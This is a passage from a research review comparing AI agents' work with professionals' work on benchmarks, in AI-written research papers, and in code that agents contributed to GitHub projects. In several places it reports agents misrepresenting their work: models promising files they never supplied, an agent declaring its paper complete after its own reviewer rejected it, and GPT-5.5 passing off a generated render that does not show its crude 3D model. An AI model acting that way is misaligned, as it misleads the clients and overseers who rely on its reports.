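| Tasks scored | 220 tasks from professionals' own jobs | 240 freelance projects | 2 research questions |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Authors of the original papers |
| Standard | At least as good as a professional's version | A reasonable client would accept it | A top conference would accept it |
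| First result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) | Both papers rejected |
| Later result | About 74% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | No further grades from the authors |

The first results for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, from October 2025, are out of date. In OpenAI's updated GDPval results, the best model wins or ties roughly 74% of the time. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) puts the top score in July at 16.1%. All these scores predate GPT-6 Astra.

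Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose partly because of better models and partly because the Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticize drafts. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the default, because it costs more to run.

In the research study, the authors scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on detecting lost accuracy 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures, but the original authors didn't grade the resulting paper.

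### What the experts objected to

Some of the rejected freelance work was simply broken or unfinished. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults they found in the launch models' deliverables, and one deliverable could have several:

| Fault | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

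A simple program could catch many of the faults in the first two rows. It could check that each file opens, or that a video isn't eight seconds long when the client asked for eight minutes. But those two rows cover at most 53% of the deliverables, since some may have both kinds of fault. Evaluators rejected about 98%, so at least about 45% were complete and opened properly but still weren't good enough. These included childlike drawings and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

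When professionals on GDPval preferred the human's version to Claude's, Gemini's or Grok's, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't supply it. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost to the human's version mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares.

Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting. It then inspected its output in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, which suggests that much of the problem was that the agent hadn't looked at its work. But looking was often not enough, since 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%.

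The research papers had a different fault, which is harder to check for: the agents handled the engineering well but drew conclusions their results didn't support. They debugged GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script to reproduce the results. In the project on lost accuracy, the agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, accepted the individual results because the same signals don't work in his own experience either, but he called the conclusion "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

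David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, made a similar complaint about its measurements. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then measured the trait mainly by counting words associated with it. The model could therefore score well just by picking up the vocabulary. Even if every experiment ran correctly, the results would be weak evidence about personality.

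These failures don't look like attempts to fool the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. But both agents stopped too soon. They rejected their early hypotheses after small tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected it again.

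### Preferring a deliverable and accepting it

A GDPval score is the share of comparisons in which judges rated the AI's deliverable as good as or better than a professional's. Two equally good professionals would each score about 50% against the other, or slightly more because ties count as successes. A score of 74% doesn't mean that 74% of the AI's work was fit to use, since an AI can beat a poor human deliverable with one that is only slightly better, and it can lose with one that any employer would accept.

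OpenAI's data show how much this matters. GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of its comparisons at launch. Other experts then rated the deliverables that had lost, and 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Another 23% preferred the AI's version after all, which leaves about 48% for "acceptable but subpar". The share of all GPT-5's deliverables that were unfit for use was therefore roughly

$(1 - 0.39) \times 0.29 \approx 0.18$

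Professionals rated only 39% of GPT-5's work as at least equal to a person's. But about 82% of it was good enough to use, assuming that all the winning deliverables were usable, which nobody checked.

This makes the Remote Labor Index's low scores more surprising, because accepting work sounds like a lower standard than preferring it. But the evaluators count a deliverable as a success only if a reasonable client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did. A client might well pay for a logo that is slightly worse than the professional's, but the scale has no clear rating for one. Even so, most of the faults that Mazeika and colleagues describe are too serious for a more lenient scale to have made much difference.

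Conference acceptance is another standard, and reviewers often disagree about which papers meet it. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. This disagreement matters most for borderline papers, so it matters less for papers that scored 1 or 2 out of 6.

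Bias is a bigger concern. The two reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's lead authors are also known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement isn't imminent. The team published the full reviews so that others could check them, and many of the criticisms are specific enough to assess without trusting the score. But the reviewers didn't grade a human-written paper under the same conditions, whereas METR included a human baseline by mixing golden patches into its maintainers' reviews. The Remote Labor Index has no such baseline either. It treats the freelancer's version as acceptable and doesn't test how often evaluators would reject a second freelancer's attempt.

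### Task length and the detail of the instructions

Differences in standards can't explain the whole gap between 74% and 16%, so differences in the tasks probably explain much of it. The most obvious is length, since the average freelance project takes about four times as long as the average GDPval task. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

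The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents still failed at some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. This is evidence against the idea that agents fall further short of experts' standards as tasks get longer, but it isn't a clean test, because the long projects are also different kinds of work from the short ones. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to compare longer and shorter versions of similar work.

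The instructions also differ in how much they specify. GDPval's prompts cover where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result, and graders rated 89% of them as well specified. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* argues that the Remote Labor Index is more realistic in this respect because freelance briefs leave more unsaid. The research questions left the most open, including which experiments to run and what would count as an answer.

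Even the freelance briefs are tidier than most jobs, since Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

### Replacing the experts with a model

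Expert review takes long enough to cancel most of the time that an agent saves. GPT-5 produced a GDPval deliverable about 90 times as fast as a professional. OpenAI then calculated what would happen if a professional reviewed the deliverable and redid the whole task whenever it was worse than a human's:

$\text{speed-up} = \dfrac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H}$

Here $H$ is the professional's time for the task (404 minutes), $M$ is the model's time (about 4.5 minutes), $R$ is the time to review the result (109 minutes) and $w$ is the win rate (0.39). The speed-up falls from 90 to 1.12. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that the professional would discard the "acceptable but subpar" work and reuse none of the rest. With the same times and a win rate of 0.74, the speed-up is about 1.85.

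A model that could replace the reviewer would therefore be valuable, but so far the results are mixed. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time, so the grader was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21. The grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models. *Joules-to-GDP* uses a different model to judge GDPval tasks and reports that three model judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, but all three could be making the same mistakes.

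A high agreement rate can also overstate how reliable evaluators are. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time at launch, but they rejected nearly everything. If each had accepted 3% of deliverables at random, two of them would still have agreed about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues, who created the index, expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex.

The Center for AI Safety's own attempt at a model judge comes closest to measuring a gap between an automated score and an expert verdict. It built an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and inspected them, then adjusted its threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier systems. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

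| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers track progress. But it overestimated how much work a client would accept by a factor of two to three. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client had asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model of the room and used an image generator to make the picture. The picture looks good on its own, and a judge would have to open the 3D file and examine the geometry to discover that the picture doesn't show the model.

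## Experiments in which agents build on earlier agent code

Many of the faults that reviewers objected to, such as a duplicated helper or a warning that bypasses `LOG_WARNING`, cause trouble only when somebody changes the code later. Several experiments from 2026 test whether such faults matter in practice or are mostly a matter of taste, by having agents build on code that an agent wrote earlier. In the two that compare agent-written and human-written starting points, the share of follow-up tasks that agents solved was 5 to 6 percentage points lower when they started from agent code. It's less clear whether the cause is untidy code or code that was already wrong.

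### How agents' code changes as they extend it

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents build programs in stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files for a piece of text or a simple pattern. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, patterns that follow the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier session. The specification covers only inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal structure and has to build on it later. If its first version looks for `.py` files in a dozen places in the code, adding other languages at the second checkpoint will be laborious.

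The first version of the benchmark had 20 problems with 93 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 11 models, passing every test at 17.2% of checkpoints. No model completed a whole problem. A later version has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 had the best rate, 14.8%. Newer models have improved little on that rate. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints compared with 29 for GPT-5.5.

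These rates are weak evidence about the code's structure, because each checkpoint repeats the tests from all earlier ones. One early mistake that the agent never repairs makes it fail every later checkpoint. Opus 4.6 passed all the tests of explicitly specified behavior at 53.8% of checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues therefore measure the code itself in two ways. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each simple `if` or loop. Each function $f$ gets a mass

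$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten small ones, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent adds a feature by growing the large function to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 360/560, or about 0.64. If it writes five more small functions instead, erosion falls to 0.4.

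The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

In the first version of the benchmark, erosion rose in 80% of runs and verbosity in 89.8%. In the larger version, the figures were 77% and 75.5%. In one run, Opus 4.6 kept adding commands to a program's main function. The function grew from 84 lines to 1,099, and its complexity rose from 29 to 285. Nine of the commands repeated the same code for reading their arguments.

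Human code scored much better, averaging 0.31 for erosion and 0.15 for verbosity in 48 maintained Python repositories, compared with 0.68 and 0.33 for agents' code. But in the larger version, which covers 473 repositories, 68% of those with enough history also became more verbose over time, not far below the share of agent runs that did. Agents' verbosity rose about six times as fast per step, although a step for an agent is a whole new feature in a small program, while a step for a repository is a sampled commit. Orlanski and colleagues say the repositories aren't a matched baseline. A matched baseline would require people to build the same programs in the same stages.

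### Whether untidy code makes the next step harder

SlopCodeBench shows that agents' code becomes untidy, but it offers little evidence that the untidiness causes later failures. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines in the program correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502).

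Orlanski and colleagues also told GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 to avoid verbose code, needless checks and oversized functions. This cut verbosity at the first checkpoint by about a third. After that, the code deteriorated at about the same rate as it did without these instructions, and no type of pass rate improved consistently. If untidiness were a major cause of failure, the cleaner programs should have passed more tests. However, a comparison over 20 problems could miss a small benefit, and the instructions may have had drawbacks. Each GPT-5.4 run cost 47.9% more with them.

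GPT-6 Astra's results are similar. Snorkel AI reports that at the model's highest effort setting, its code has a verbosity of 0.158, about the median for human repositories. But the code's erosion is still 0.559, and the model passes every test at only slightly more checkpoints than older models that write much more verbose code.

There is some evidence that early design matters. On the code-search problem, all seven configurations passed every test at the first two checkpoints, some with flexible designs and some with rigid ones. At the third, Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests, while two other models passed about half. But the third checkpoint is also a harder task, and Opus 4.6 may be better at it. Researchers can separate the effect of the inherited code from the difficulty of the task only by giving the same agent the same task with two different starting codebases.

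### The same task from two starting points

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, take tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks. Their method, CodeThread, deletes the bodies of the functions involved in a task, and an agent rewrites them from a description. The rewritten code must pass all the tests that passed before, and it must not already solve the benchmark's issue. The agent then tries to solve the issue twice, once on its own version of the code and once on the human original.

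On the 406 tasks that all four models share, the published percentages convert to these counts:

| Model | Solved from human code | Solved from agent code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

The average drop is 5.5 points. The largest, which the abstract highlights, is 13.1 points for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 had no net loss. It dropped 12.5 points on FeatBench, a benchmark of new features, but this amounts to two tasks because FeatBench contributes only 16 of the shared tasks.

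In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow agents for one more step. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Unlike in CodeThread, the agent builds on its earlier code even if that code failed its tests.

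Five coding systems, each tested with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), all did worse when building on their own code. Their average solve rate on the later tasks was 5.6 points lower (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. On the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs scored 1.8 points higher, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses.

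The gap widens to 14.0 points if an agent also has to leave all the earlier tests passing. In this experiment, inherited agent code made agents fail more often, but when they succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens building on their own code.

### Broken behavior or poor structure

Pan and colleagues then split the later tasks by whether the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier change, which it did in 68% of cases.

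| Agent's starting code | Later tasks | New task and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | Same, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 |

The drop to 1.9% is partly due to how success is defined, since a task in that row counts as a success only if the agent also repairs faults it wasn't asked to fix. The last column avoids this problem by looking only at the new task. When that column is weighted by the number of tasks, starting points that already failed a test account for about 92% of the overall loss.

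In one project, python_unidiff, an old fault led to a new one. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task called for similar handling elsewhere, and the agent reused its faulty method. When the same agent started that task from the developers' code instead, it reused their correct method.

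But most of these inherited failures come from work that had already failed its tests. Agents solved the first task only about 43% of the time, so more than half of the second tasks began with failing tests. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task. An automated grader would have rejected this work, and a real project that ran those tests in continuous integration would probably never have merged it.

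Only the 647 tasks where the earlier tests passed can therefore show whether defects that tests miss do harm later. Pan and colleagues excluded 28 that the agent's earlier work had already solved or that they couldn't check, leaving 619. When agents had to satisfy both old and new tests on these tasks, they did 2.7 points better from their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. Pan and colleagues conclude that this rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point.

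That is true only of the combined measure. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse when building on their own code, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, so a modest disadvantage is still possible. The 619 tasks also follow earlier work that the agent did well, in projects with a median of only 1,744 lines, where poor structure has had little time to cause trouble.

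### Behavior that no test covers

CodeThread's agents lose about 5 points even though they start only from code that passes every existing test. This is a larger loss than SWE-Maintain found, but the two results may be compatible. If every run is independent, the rough 95% interval for CodeThread's overall loss is 3.5 to 6.8 points, which just overlaps with SWE-Maintain's upper limit of 3.8. CodeThread's agents also have more of their own code to deal with, because they have rewritten the functions involved in the next task, while in SWE-Maintain 78 of the 200 later changes don't touch any file that the developers' earlier changes had touched.

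To find out why agents did worse on agent code, Patel and colleagues compared 405 runs in which the two starting points led to different results. They measured the inherited code's cyclomatic complexity, its length and two other standard indicators of maintainability. None of these predicted which starting point would succeed, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

Changes the agent had made to how a function checks its inputs or handles errors were a better predictor. With such changes, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model labeled the changes, and a human check of 50 labels confirmed 48.

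The catch-all patch for `read_table`, which hides the error for a missing file, is a change of this kind. Suppose the next task is to show the user a message when a file is missing. An agent starting from the original code can catch the error and display the message, but one starting from the patched code never receives the error and will probably fail unless it notices why.

The clearest signal in CodeThread also points to wrong behavior rather than poor structure. SWE-Maintain counts behavior as broken only when a test fails, while CodeThread also detects behavior changes that the existing tests don't cover.

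In 262 cases, agents succeeded only when starting from the human code, and the agent's rewrite differed from that code in more than style. A model judge traced 54 of the failures (20.6%) to such a difference, but Patel and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of most of the others. The inherited code may not have caused many of them, because each agent had only one attempt from each starting point and could have failed by chance. Overall, agents succeeded only from human code in about 292 cases and only from agent code in about 162. If the 162 were all due to chance, and chance produced as many cases in the other direction, only about 130 of the 292 would reflect the starting code. The 54 traced failures would then be a large part of that number.

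Code structure could explain some of the rest, but the standard indicators are a poor test of this because they wouldn't detect the faults that maintainers complained about. For example, when METR's agent wrote a second helper for counting visible characters, it added little complexity to any one function. The harm, if any, would come when someone fixed a bug in one helper and forgot the other.

### How much wider tests would catch

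If broken behavior causes most of the harm, better testing would prevent much of it. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests from earlier tasks before they finish, and their results suggest this would address the largest source of loss. The agents in SWE-Maintain couldn't do this because those tests were hidden. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark that follows agents through a series of changes, also found that the 20 models it tested had particular trouble keeping old behavior working.

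The existing tests wouldn't catch a change in behavior that they don't cover. To catch it, somebody has to think of the missing-file case and write a test for it, and the agent that overlooked the case is unlikely to.

Some faults are harder to catch with tests. In parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, Claude Code had to make the main class work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The project's developers had fixed this by defining the name once for the whole file. The agent replaced it only in the places the task exercised, and its code passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the shared definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed in places unrelated to the new task. These failures are partly a product of replaying history, since a developer working on the agent's version would have noticed the missing name immediately.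 But no test of behavior at the time of the first change could have distinguished the two fixes if both worked.

Researchers can write checks for particular structural faults if they know what to look for. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) tests whether agents keep a repository maintainable. Of its 483 results, 239 behaved correctly, but 64 of those (about 27%) had the wrong structure. The tasks were designed to expose such faults, so ordinary work may have fewer.

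Pan and colleagues advise practitioners to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structural drift. Three small changes to a small project are thin support for this advice. If it is right, there is less reason to think that longer tasks would train agents to write clean code, because clean code would not help them in the later steps.

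### When people maintain the code

Both paired experiments use agents as the later maintainers, and human maintainers may have different difficulties. Patel and colleagues left humans out because they would have had to recruit many developers.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a controlled trial with people, although it concerns AI assistants rather than agents working alone. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) set out the trial's design and questions in advance. The researchers randomly assigned new developers, who did not use AI, to extend solutions from an earlier phase of the study. They wanted to know whether people could extend AI-assisted code more efficiently and whether the result would be better.

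The trial found no clear evidence that AI-assisted code was more efficient to extend, and any speed advantage was small and statistically unreliable. It also didn't show that such code was harder to extend, though it couldn't rule that out. The first group of developers worked alongside the AI and could reject or rewrite its suggestions, so the second group inherited code that a person had already reviewed. Unreviewed agent code could be harder to take over, especially if it lacks the documentation a newcomer would need.

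## Merging, review and survival of agent code in real projects

Researchers use GitHub's public records to study what happens when people use agents in their own projects, which controlled experiments can't show. The records show who opened each pull request, whether anyone merged it and what happened to the code afterwards. Most of these studies draw on AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Because their samples overlap, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Most of the pull requests date from 2025, so the agents that opened them are at least a year old.

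### How often projects merge agents' work

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The projects merged 71% overall, but the rate was 83% for OpenAI Codex, which opened nearly two-thirds of the pull requests, and 51% for the other four agents combined.

The rate also depended on the task. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 79% of changes to continuous integration and 74% of changes to build files, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. The mix of agents doesn't explain this, since all five had a higher merge rate for documentation than for bug fixes or performance work. A maintainer can often check a corrected paragraph by reading it, while a bug fix requires them to understand the code around it. (METR's complaint about documentation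 was a different one, that agents leave it out when their task is to write code.)

Each additional failed check in continuous integration was associated with about 15% lower odds that a pull request would be merged. The unmerged pull requests also tended to change more lines and files.

### Rejections for quality and for other reasons

To find out why pull requests fail, Ehsani and colleagues read 562 that projects had not merged. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, did the same for bug fixes alone. Of 8,106 such pull requests, projects had merged 65%, closed 26% without merging and left 9% open. Two of the researchers spent about 100 hours sorting 326 of the closed ones by their main reason for failure. The two sets of categories differ, but they fit roughly into four groups:

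| Main reason | All kinds of task (562) | Bug fixes only (326) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code: failed tests or builds, wrong or incomplete work | 133 (24%) | 126 (39%) |
| Duplicate, already solved or no longer needed | 142 (25%) | 98 (30%) |
| No review, unfinished review, inactivity or no explanation | 228 (41%) | 76 (23%) |
| Unwanted, declined after review, or other | 59 (10%) | 26 (8%) |

Faulty code was the recorded reason in a quarter to two-fifths of the cases, and most of that code had failed an automatic check. In the first column, 99 of the 133 faulty pull requests failed tests or builds. In the second, 76 of the 126 failed tests, builds or deployment. A benchmark's grader would probably have rejected many of these pull requests too.

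The silent closures are hard to interpret because a maintainer who glances at a poor patch and closes it leaves the same record as one who never opened it. Counting every silent or declined pull request in the first column as a quality rejection would raise the share of quality rejections from 24% to about 75%. Duplicates are easier to interpret. One maintainer closed a pull request because another pull request had combined all the related changes, so the closure isn't evidence against the code in either one.

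Neither set of categories covers working but badly written code, and each pull request gets only one main reason. These counts therefore can't show how often maintainers reject working code for the faults that METR's reviewers found in blind reviews of patches.

### Why a merge is weak evidence of quality

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person running them, who usually merges the result. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to decide whether to merge. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, the three agents that use their operator's account have the highest merge rates (83%, 65% and 59%), ahead of Devin (54%) and Copilot (43%). A buyer who uses these rates to rank code quality may be comparing approval procedures instead.

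Acceptance also varies with a project's record of merging agent code. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Projects accepted 33% of these when they had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests, and 84% when they had merged over 90%. The type of inefficiency and the presence of tests or a performance measurement made no detectable difference. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected pull requests.

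Qi and colleagues also compared agents with people in five busy projects, using every kind of pull request opened in the first half of 2025:

| | Agents (1,059) | People (953) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Most of the difference in overall merge rates comes from pull requests that nobody else approved. If projects had merged unapproved agent work as often as unapproved human work, the agents' overall rate would have been

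$0.35 \times 0.95 + 0.65 \times 0.61 \approx 0.73$

instead of 0.41. People often merged their own work. Someone other than the author merged only 35% of the human pull requests, so the authors must have merged about 45% themselves. Reviewers did approve agents' work less often, though, and the difference remained when Qi and colleagues compared changes of similar size in the same project by authors with a similar standing there.

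When the project and the agent are the same, merged work seems to be better on average than rejected work. Qi and colleagues took 40 pairs of performance fixes, each pair by the same agent in the same project, with one fix merged and the other rejected. They hid the outcomes and asked a language model which fix it would merge. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, mostly because that fix was easier to read or added less complexity. Comparing merge rates across projects or agents is much less informative.

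### Merged fixes that did not deliver

Performance fixes are useful for testing what a merge establishes, because the claimed improvement can be measured. Qi and colleagues took 30 merged fixes that included test changes, built the code before and after each fix, and ran both versions repeatedly on workloads of three sizes.

Eighteen of the 30 fixes delivered the claimed speedup. Three made the code faster but by less than claimed, six produced no gain of at least 5%, and three made it slower. With so few fixes, the 95% confidence interval for the share that delivered the full speedup runs from about 42% to 75%. Qi and colleagues re-ran only agents' fixes, so it isn't clear whether fixes written by people would have done better.

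The tests that came with the fixes did little to show which fixes worked. In 28 cases the tests could run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed. A performance fix should leave the results unchanged, so a test of behavior normally passes both before and after the fix and can't show whether the code got faster. Only 2 of the 30 fixes came with tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

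A performance test can be useless if its time limit is too high. In a fix for the build tool rsbuild, Copilot added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 41 microseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

Qi and colleagues also generated new tests to compare each fix with the code it replaced. In 14 of the 30 cases, the merged fix changed the program's behavior in a way the fix's description didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle.

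An agent's pull request to the Java library java-util shows several of these problems. It replaced a search that checks every key in a small table with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the number of keys left to check and only works if the keys are in order. On the four keys that the pull request used, the new search was 9% slower, though on 600 keys it was 4.8 times as fast. The new search could also miss a key if somebody had added the keys in descending order, a bug that the project later fixed. Some of the pull request's own tests failed on the merged code.

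### Reverts and repairs after a merge

If agents' merged code were much worse than people's, projects should have to undo or repair it more often. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, checked for this in 37,623 pull requests, 33,596 by agents and 4,027 by people. For each merged pull request, Kraishan searched the next 90 days for commits that touched its most-changed file and had a message describing a revert (the undoing of an earlier change).

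| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Codex's revert rate is significantly lower than people's and Devin's is significantly higher, while the other agents show no significant difference. Pooling the agents would hide this. The pooled revert rate is about 8%, which looks better than people's, but it rises to 13% without Codex.

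The human and agent pull requests are only partly matched by project. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests, but those projects contain only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, merged or not. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes in the table must therefore come from other projects, where developers may revert code more or less readily. The search could also count a revert of an unrelated change to the same file, and it misses cases in which a developer rewrote the code without reverting it.

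Kraishan's other measure, follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, favors some agents even more. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. But the measure divides by the number of lines changed, and the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's. Without that division, files that Claude Code had changed received nearly as many follow-up commits as files that people had changed.

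*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) reports a less favorable result. Xia and Miller followed every line that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded when and why a later commit first changed or deleted it. They compared the two groups using a hazard ratio. If 10 in 1,000 untouched human lines are changed or deleted in a given week, a hazard ratio of 1.1 means that 11 in 1,000 untouched agent lines are.

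Xia and Miller found no clear overall difference in how soon agents' and people's lines changed (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines needed corrective work, mostly bug fixes, at a rate 49% higher than people's (interval 5% to 112%). The absolute difference is small, since within 180 days a bug fix had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

Agents' commits also introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code, and 51% more of the most serious kind. These warnings come from an automatic scanner and may include false alarms. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code.

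Xia and Miller's results varied widely between projects. Projects that merged more of their pull requests without review tended to have more trouble with agents' code. The hazard ratio for agents' lines was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review. This fits the idea that review catches faults that automatic checks miss, but the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. The six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined together explained only about 6% of the variation.

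The two sets of results may be compatible. Most bug fixes change a few lines and leave the rest of a contribution in place, so they wouldn't count as reverts. Agents' code could need somewhat more repair than people's without projects reverting it more often.

### How measurement choices change the verdict

Other studies disagree more directly about whether agents' code lasts longer or less long than people's. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analyzed one dataset in 88 ways to find out how much of this disagreement comes from the method. The dataset contains 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. They treated Devin, which people usually give whole tasks, separately from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which people supervise more closely.

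For the supervised agents, the choices affected the size of the difference but almost never its direction, and their code lasted at least as long as people's. For Devin, ordinary choices reversed the result:

| How lines are counted | Devin's hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every line, including bundled and generated files | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Every line, without those files | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
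| The same, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Every pull request counts equally | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Every block of added lines counts equally | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |

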